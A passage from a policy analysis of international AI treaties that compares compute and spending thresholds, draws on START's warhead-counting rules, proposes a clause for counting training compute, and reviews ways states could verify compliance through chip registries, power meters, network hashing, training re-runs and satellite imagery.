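Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies. In their sample text, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The rules can then apply to everything the developer does, including its work on small models.

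The best argument for a threshold on company spending is that some dangers do not come from any single model. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model without any of them crossing a compute threshold. A spy could steal an algorithm that lets a rival train powerful models of its own. "A new model" is also hard to define when developers keep fine-tuning and combining the models they have. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products, so legislators would have to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

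Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. Should it include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to run an experiment that failed to improve the model? They do not think such questions are unanswerable, but a legislator would have to answer many of them precisely, and developers would have reason to exploit the answers.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers. This is a good answer in the United States, but in a treaty between rival states, no court could order the companies to disclose their accounts, and a government laboratory may not have a separate budget to inspect. A billion dollars also pays for more researchers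 in some countries than in others.

The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. A compute threshold has the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer one. But the objection does make it hard to present developer regulation as a complete solution to the weapons problem.

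States could avoid auditing budgets by naming the covered developers in an annex to the treaty. The list would be easy to apply, but it would omit secret government projects, and new developers would not be covered until both sides agreed to add them.

A hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention seems more promising for a treaty. Once a developer had trained a single model above the compute threshold, the rules would apply to its activities as a whole. The parties would still have to verify only training compute, but a company like OpenAI could no longer keep a model such as o1-mini outside the treaty just by making it small. The treaty would still not cover small models from developers that had never trained a large one.

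### Clusters and training runs

MIRI's draft agreement limits computing clusters as well as training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

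A cluster occupies a building, draws electricity and is likely to stay in place, so an inspector can visit it and count the chips. A training run leaves the chips looking the same as before, so once it is over, inspectors have to work out from records which chips ran, for how long, how hard and on which model.

Suppose an inspector finds a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed, so the cluster can perform at most about 1.9 × 10²³. The inspector cannot tell from this capacity how much compute was used to train any particular model. The cluster may have trained one model, trained ten, or spent the week answering users' questions, and the developer may have trained part of a model at another site.

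A limit on clusters cannot determine which models are covered, and it would burden companies that buy chips only to run existing models. But it can support a limit on training runs. A cheat who stayed within MIRI's cluster limit would have to run the chips for two years to reach the prohibited level of training, even if inspectors never found them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts this direct connection between training compute and hardware as an advantage because governments can coordinate rules on models with rules on computing infrastructure.

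### How START counted warheads

Arms control negotiators have used proxies before. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear warheads, but missiles and bombers were much easier to observe. They counted those instead and attributed a set number of warheads to each one based on its type. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links these rules to the technical difficulty of verification.

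Under Article III of the US State Department's *START Treaty*, the parties assumed that every deployed launcher, such as a silo or a submarine's launch tube, contained a missile. They agreed in a separate memorandum how many warheads each existing type of missile counted for. For a new type, the starting point was the largest number of re-entry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) used in any flight test of it. Fifty silos for a type counted at ten warheads would therefore add 500 to a country's total, even if each missile carried only three. Each country's total could not exceed 6,000.

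Under the rules, if a missile performed the manoeuvres for releasing a re-entry vehicle during a test, the parties counted a release even if it released nothing. This prevented a country from practising the release of ten warheads while declaring only three.

This let both sides calculate the total without revealing how many warheads each missile actually carried. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the parties to the more closely verified arms treaties declared their weapons and checked each other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. They also used radar to follow missile tests.

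The counting rules for bombers show the attraction of a fixed number even more clearly. Each American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and each Soviet one as eight, up to an agreed number of aircraft. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each. When the two countries negotiated a successor treaty, New START, the United States offered to count the weapons on its bombers, but Russia objected to the transparency this would require. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a specialist website, pointed out that they could have assigned each bomber ten warheads, which requires no transparency.

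In return, the parties accepted large errors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty* (2010) reports that in 2009 the United States had 5,916 warheads under START's rules, but only 2,202 operationally deployed by its own count. Part of the gap came from empty silos and from submarines that no longer carried nuclear missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, Ukraine was still counted as having 866 warheads after all its warheads had gone to Russia, because its missiles and bombers had not yet been destroyed. The rules could also undercount. An American bomber that counted as ten warheads could carry up to 20 cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

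Some of the overcounting was deliberate. A country could quickly add warheads to a missile that was not fully loaded, so it was reasonable to count what the missile could carry. Drafters of an AI treaty could defend a compute threshold on similar grounds, because a model trained with a lot of compute may have abilities that its developer has not yet discovered.

A crude counting rule may also be better than none. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their arsenals to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each, but did not define which warheads counted. The United States counted those ready for launch, while Russia rejected that interpretation and never supplied a comparable figure. Under New START, signed in 2010, the two countries counted the re-entry vehicles actually on deployed missiles, as the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains. They still counted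 each bomber as one warhead.

But START had safeguards that a compute threshold would lack. The parties based the warhead numbers for new missiles on flight tests that the other side could watch. The corresponding evidence for AI comes from capability tests, and the most relevant ones may be secret. START also prohibited both countries from deploying a missile with more warheads than they had attributed to it. If they lowered the number for a type by more than two, they had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and install a new one.

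An AI treaty cannot simply prohibit models that are more dangerous than expected for their training compute, because inspectors would need a capability test to find a violation. The nearest equivalent is MIRI's proposal to restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. This would slow the growth in capabilities of models trained below the compute threshold, but inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips.

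## Setting the number and the counting rule

The treaty needs a rule for counting training compute as well as a numerical threshold. Two governments could agree on 10²⁵ FLOP and still disagree about which models it covers, because one might count only the main training run while the other also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate training data.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

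The first method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. This range comes from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

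The second method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This count suits a dense transformer, a common language-model design in which every parameter helps to process every token.

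Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knew the number of days but had to guess the utilisation would estimate 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 35% and 4.3 × 10²⁵ at 45%.

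Utilisation is only one reason the two methods disagree. Chip records include everything the chips did, even work that the treaty may not count. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation for Llama that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. That gap is small, but the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information.

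Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and then average them. Their main text uses the geometric mean, but their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP and the other gives 1.19 × 10²⁴. The geometric mean is just above 10²⁴ and the harmonic mean is just below it, so a treaty with that threshold would cover the model under the main text's rule but not under the annex's.

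The EU accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. A developer could then report 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.4 × 10²⁵, and stay below the EU's threshold. Rival states could avoid arguments about averages and margins by requiring both estimates and using the higher one. This would cover a few models that are actually below the threshold, which seems acceptable.

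### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Laws mostly use compute thresholds to trigger reporting and testing, whereas several treaty proposals use them to ban training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which, including MIRI's draft, set a numerical threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would ban it above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵.

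| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Function | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumes systemic risk; triggers notification, evaluation and security duties | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Triggered reports on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
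| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Triggers transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Triggers safety and incident-reporting duties for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training; 10²² | Ban above the first two; monitoring above the third | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | Proposal |
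| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷; 10²⁵ | Ban; licence | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷; 10²⁵ | Ban; licence | Proposal |

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Llama 3.1 405B is 38 times over the lowest limit and 26 times below the highest.

The choice of number greatly affects how many models a rule covers. The EU also uses a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the European Commission's consultation paper suggested 10²² FLOP, but the final figure in the Commission's *General FAQ* is 10²³. Even at that level, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models in July 2025 and thought another 126 might qualify, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10²⁴ in mid-2025.

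Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its main threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They wanted it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which the regulator would have enough staff to evaluate, and to exclude older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Staff capacity is a weaker reason for a threshold in a treaty without shared tests, because the number of models officials can evaluate does not show how many are dangerous.

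### How MIRI chose its numbers

MIRI set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the training compute of some near-frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the methods of the time, but it wanted a margin for better methods because it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. States have previously accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

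The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training deals with models that already exist. Many of those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP have openly released weights, so no authority can stop people from using them. But Scher and colleagues think an authority can stop people from modifying them heavily.

Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance and get approval. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach this level, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident. Models trained with about this much compute have so far seemed harmless. Inspectors could also watch runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see if small models were becoming more capable despite the agreement's limits on research.

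MIRI's times assume the chips run at their full rated speed. At 40% utilisation, the week becomes about 18 days, and the two years needed to reach 10²⁴ become five. Someone cheating could recover some of this time by using a less precise number format, which can double a chip's speed.

Rules with the same thresholds can differ in strictness. *Article IV* from *If Anyone Builds It*, another version of the training article, uses the same three thresholds, but it allows a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ to go ahead if the authority neither replies nor extends the deadline within 30 days. In Scher and colleagues' version, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve such a run in writing.

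MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a model with other notable dangerous capabilities. It describes its thresholds as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods available before the agreement. Because of this uncertainty, it sets them well below the frontier.

That is a reasonable way to choose a number if the danger is human extinction and a halt is acceptable, but the drafter of a weapons treaty can't use it to set the threshold. When MIRI calls the frontier models of 2025 not yet dangerous, it means that they don't pose the danger a superintelligence would. It also notes that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons. If those models do give such help, a weapons treaty needs a threshold below the compute used to train them, and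 10²⁷ is probably too high.

Governments could improve on a guess without exchanging tests. Each could run its own secret tests on open models whose training compute is known, find roughly the training compute at which worrying results begin, and propose a number. The other side would see only the number, so it could not tell whether the number reflected the test results or the sizes of the models that the two countries' companies planned to train.

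### What the count includes

Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, and they list exclusions. When a developer is unsure, a computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The second question matters because some models learn from their own output. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

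The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act are broader. Developers should generally include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The two rules are the same for ordinary training but differ on several points that a treaty would have to settle.

**Post-training.** In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large first run. They argued that scaling laws cover only pre-training compute, so a threshold on total compute would have no empirical basis. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute and, excluding a small robotics model, had added at most 14% in the cases they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be a heavy burden.

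The second reason soon became outdated. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, which counts post-training. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Including post-training compute stops a developer from escaping the treaty by moving work out of the first run, but the count is still a poor measure of what post-training achieves. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, far more than adding 20% to the total would reflect.

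Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks about them. Treaty drafters should be wary of this exemption because it could excuse a developer from reporting almost as much post-training as DeepSeek used, and under a treaty there may be no regulator to ask about what was left out.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. The AI Act's recitals list generating synthetic data among the activities that count toward training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

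Erben and colleagues would exclude any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests the opposite. They argue that auditors can hardly establish which model wrote a dataset, and that a company should not be worse off for generating data than for buying it. But their exclusion would let a developer leave a great deal of computation uncounted. A developer might also exploit the Commission's exemption by publishing its own dataset to avoid counting it. A treaty could prevent this by exempting only data that someone else had already published.

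**Distillation.** Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B. By the formula, training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so producing the text takes another 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, the small model is permitted if the parties count only its own training and prohibited if they also count the compute used to generate the text. Llama's own training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than either figure.

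Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to train a teacher model that is no longer being trained. They would count the compute it uses to produce "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but not the compute it uses to produce ordinary reusable text. The same teacher could therefore add a large amount to the count or nothing, depending on the form of its answers.

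A developer that buys answers from another company's model does not know how much compute it took to generate them. The parties to an AI treaty could attribute a fixed amount of compute, perhaps 10¹² FLOP, to every token from an outside model, as START's parties attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile of a given type.

**Merged models.** When a developer combines the weights of several models into one, the Commission adds up the compute used for all of them. Erben and colleagues would generally count a shared starting model once and add the separate training that followed. But if a developer assembles existing models into a mixture of experts, they would count only the largest, so a mixture of ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵, not 10²⁶. They argue that combining models mostly draws on abilities the parts already have, but they concede that a developer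 might use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's rule is therefore safer for a treaty between rivals.

**Abandoned runs.** Both European rules exclude experiments that contribute nothing to the model except what the developers learned from them. This is sensible if the treaty covers models. But if it bans training runs, as MIRI's draft does, an abandoned run above the limit is itself a violation, whatever happened to the weights. Copying the exclusion into such a ban would let a developer train a prohibited model and then declare the run a failure.

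**Number formats.** Chips can work with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and each halving roughly doubles the chips' speed. Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, because models trained with the same number of operations are almost equally capable in any of these formats. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under both rules, a developer can't lower its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

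More radical formats are harder to account for. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall to as little as 0.16, so a model with Llama's parameters and training data would count as only about 10²⁴ FLOP. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. The rule in MIRI's draft is better here because a developer would have to count every operation, even if it used little electricity.

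**Models older than the treaty**

The EU gives developers of models released before August 2025 two more years to comply, and does not require them to retrain a model if that is impossible. MIRI would leave existing models in use and treat any further training as post-training, which it would limit to 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI's limit would block large post-training runs but allow small modifications, some of which can noticeably improve a particular skill. Erben and colleagues guess that one stage of Meta's fine-tuning of Llama took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so Meta could not repeat it. DeepSeek's post-training of R1, at an estimated 8 × 10²³ FLOP, would also be illegal. But when the Allen Institute for AI adapted Llama into Tülu, training it to give the answers people prefer took only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The institute could do this about 200 times before reaching the limit.

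### A sample clause

The clause below uses 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's threshold and the licensing level in two of the treaty proposals. The clause suits a treaty that imposes duties such as notification. A ban would need to count training runs instead of models.

1. A covered model is an AI model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.
2. Cumulative training compute includes all pre-training and post-training, the training of any earlier model whose weights the model contains, and the generation of data or feedback for its training, even if the developer discarded some of the output.
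3. It excludes evaluations, experiments that contributed no weights or data to the model, data that another party had already published, and the training of models that supplied only data or feedback.
4. Every operation counts as one, whatever the number format. Inactive parameters add nothing.
5. The developer estimates the total from chip records and from the model's design, and declares the higher figure.
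6. A modified version of a covered model needs its own declaration only if the modification took more than 10²³ operations.
7. For models completed before this treaty enters into force, these duties begin one year after that date.

The table applies the clause to four models.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Covered | An exemption for older models |
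| Tülu 3 405B | Llama's, plus about 5 × 10²⁰ for preference training | Covered as a version of Llama, with no declaration of its own | Counting only the modifier's own compute |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Counting inactive parameters |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | Not covered on the published estimate | Large amounts of uncounted data generation |

Only Llama's result is safe from arguments about what to count, though it still depends on how the treaty treats older models. Tülu shows why the sixth paragraph is needed. Without it, everyone who made a small change to Llama would have to file a declaration, which is the burden that worried Heim and Koessler. (The result assumes that the other stages of Tülu's training were also small.)

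DeepSeek-R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters that uses about 37 billion of them for each token. If a drafter copied the formula without specifying active parameters, the estimate for the first run would rise about 18-fold, from 3 × 10²⁴ to more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the treaty would cover R1.

Whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B crosses the threshold could depend on information that only OpenAI has. The model would cross it if OpenAI had used a further 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the training data, which the clause requires OpenAI to count. That is a lot of compute, enough for a teacher model with a trillion active parameters to generate about 2.5 trillion tokens, but another government could not rule it out from the published estimate.

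Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would settle the last two cases, since both models would be covered according to their published estimates. It would also create new borderline cases among smaller models, which more developers can afford to train.

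## Verifying compliance without exchanging weapons knowledge

The sample clause requires developers to declare their training compute, but someone has to check those declarations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported figures, and none has an independent technical check. A rival government needs such a check more than a domestic regulator does, because it cannot demand a company's files.

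Suppose a Chinese company declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁵. The United States must check that this run did not use twice as much, and that China has not trained a larger model without declaring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into the same two tasks. It then divides the search for undeclared runs into accounting for the chips in data centres that inspectors know about and looking for data centres they don't.

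Inspectors can use compute accounting for known data centres. They calculate how much computation a set of chips could have done in a given period, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder would be enough to train an undeclared covered model. For example, 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to confirm at least 84% of that work, or about 97% for a company with 100,000 chips.

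Even an honest declaration of training compute may not match the number of operations the chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector could not immediately tell whether the difference came from repetition or a second run. The sample clause reduces this problem by requiring the developer to calculate both figures.

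### Counting the chips

A chip registry lists every AI chip with its identifier, owner and location. Governments would record each new chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and note the data centre that receives it. Owners would declare their existing chips when the treaty began.

This is feasible because the industry is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers Control Most Compute*, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the registry could therefore start from those companies' purchase records, but China would have to open its own chip factories to the same tracking.

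A registry shows how many chips each company has and where they are, but not what the chips are being used for. Governments could start one now with ordinary records. In a more automated version, each chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, which would estimate its location from how long the replies took. Scher and Thiergart think this version would take two to four years to develop. It also requires chips that can keep their identifying keys secret.

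Inspectors would verify the registry by counting the chips on site and checking their identifiers. They would also install cameras and monitor the entrances so that no chip could enter or leave unrecorded. START allowed similar monitoring at the gates of missile factories. Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could begin counting chips within a year and have the entrances under joint monitoring within two. Persuading governments to admit the inspectors might take longer. Inspectors would learn the site's location, capacity and layout, but they would not need to see any code.

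Inspectors could also confirm that some chips cannot take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry users' questions and the model's written answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that joint training normally requires. A pod of 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The method needs only existing networking equipment with small changes, and Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the most promising options if states need verification soon. Its weaknesses are that it could prevent companies from serving images and video, and that new training methods might need less communication.

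### Checking what the chips did

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter should indicate how much a chip computed. The basic relationship is simple:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The inspector measures the energy to estimate the number of operations, but the other two quantities vary. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured them on Nvidia A100 chips. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending largely on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The same energy reading could therefore correspond to operation counts that differ by a factor of nearly two.

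They summarise the uncertainty as β, the most hidden computation that a meter reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period using the declared number format. It can exceed 1 because some formats are faster than others. If inspectors had only the meter and a way to confirm the declared format, β could be as high as 1.16. This is a worst-case bound, but the researchers also demonstrated the weakness in practice with two runs that used the same energy even though one included extra work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

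If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, β would fall to about 0.34. With every further restriction the researchers considered, it would fall to 0.059. However, nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed, and some of the restrictions are assumptions about what kind of work the other side might hide. Nor has anyone shown that the result applies to a whole data centre. If it did, a β of 0.059 across 20,000 H100s would leave room for about 9 × 10²⁴ hidden operations in 90 days. After 100 days, the total would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵.

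Electrical measurements may better show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing to one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours while it trained a small model, answered prompts or sat idle. A program learned the current patterns of permitted activities and flagged anything else. On the test day, it detected all 188 scored periods of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

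That is an impressive result for one chip, but the method is still at the research stage. Inspectors would first need trustworthy recordings of the permitted work, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. If 20,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would also have to deal with about 55,000 false alarms a day.

Network measurement monitors the data entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string that changes if the data change but cannot practically be turned back into them. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data. The inspectors could later choose some hashes and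 require the company to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work could have produced those data.

Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of the records were false, the chance that a sample of k records contained no false ones would be about 0.999ᵏ. For 3,200 records this is roughly 4%, so inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but would not directly stop the work. It is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

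The most direct way to check a declared run is to repeat some of it. Repeating all of it would be expensive and would not give a clear answer. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, and both results are valid. But a short stretch that starts from the same saved state and uses the same data should give nearly the same result each time. The check would work as follows:

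1. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved state.
2. After training, the inspectors choose some stretches at random.
3. The developer supplies the saved states, code and data for those stretches to a computer that both sides trust.
4. The computer repeats the stretches and compares the results with the next saved states.

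Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, because honest runs on different hardware can diverge numerically, as *OVIG* (2026) points out. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that reruns training steps inside a protected area of the hardware, which has room for them because each check covers only a small part of the training. Both systems are meant for customers checking a company they have hired, and rival governments would attack them with far greater resources than such a company.

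Repeating part of a training run should take a manageable amount of compute. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. Trust is a bigger obstacle, because the developer would have to bring its code, weights and data into the facility, even though in principle the inspectors would learn only whether the declaration was correct. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government may come to consider these as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. No facility exists today that both the US and Chinese governments would trust with them.

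Chips could eventually count their own operations securely, which would avoid much of this work. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that the meters would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari concludes more generally that the hardware a treaty most needs is the least mature.

Human sources are available sooner. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and say these need relatively little preparation. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in an interview might also reveal far more about a model than a power meter could.

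### Facilities that nobody declared

A treaty may have to lower its threshold as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten examine which forms of verification would still work. They expect control of known chips to survive, because inspectors can monitor each chip however low the threshold is. In the worst case, inspectors can have a site switched off and check that it stays off. Enforcement would cost more, because more actors would be able to break the rules. Tracking new chips would also broadly still work, at a higher cost. Detection of hidden facilities would fail, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

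Governments and researchers can already search for data centres by satellite without permission from the country they are observing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts find candidate sites through imagery, news reports, company announcements and other public sources. They then use the images and any permits to estimate a site's power and computing capacity, but the images do not show what the chips are computing.

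Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting data centers above about 10 MW, the power needed by roughly 10,000 H100s. A facility of that size has an unusually large cooling plant for its building, while at 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. In a test they cite, a classifier found all the facilities above 10 MW and missed the four below it. This detection limit comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. For hidden facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

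The largest commercial sites are far above the limit. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists five that each draw more than 600 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also gives about 15%, but for 13 American sites and a world total of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so the figure is a poor guide to what a government could find if it searched for facilities of every size.

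Ownership records cover more of the 20.2 million chips, and Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A hidden site at the detection limit would need only 1% of that million, though the unaccounted-for chips are not necessarily in secret facilities.

The table shows how long hidden facilities of different sizes would need to reach three possible thresholds at 40% utilisation.

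| Size of facility | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A site at the detection limit would have to run for almost ten months to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives informants and intelligence agencies time to notice it. It would reach 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁴ in only three days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one tool among several for future agreements. Satellites might be one of the main tools for enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶, but at 10²⁴ they would contribute little beyond finding the largest sites.

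MIRI's draft agreement limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, which satellites can't find, so the limit depends almost entirely on the chip registry. Even a registry that covered 99.9% of 20.2 million chips would miss about 20,000, enough for two facilities of 10,000 chips each.

A high threshold is therefore easier to verify, while a low one works only if the parties can account for nearly every chip.

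### What the inspectors would learn

The secrecy argument depends on states being able to check compute without revealing weapons knowledge. They can do this with registries, inspections, power meters and satellite images. Re-running part of a training run is a partial exception, because a defence laboratory that trained a model on classified weapons data would have to bring some of that data into the shared facility. The assumption is therefore more reliable for commercial models than for military ones.

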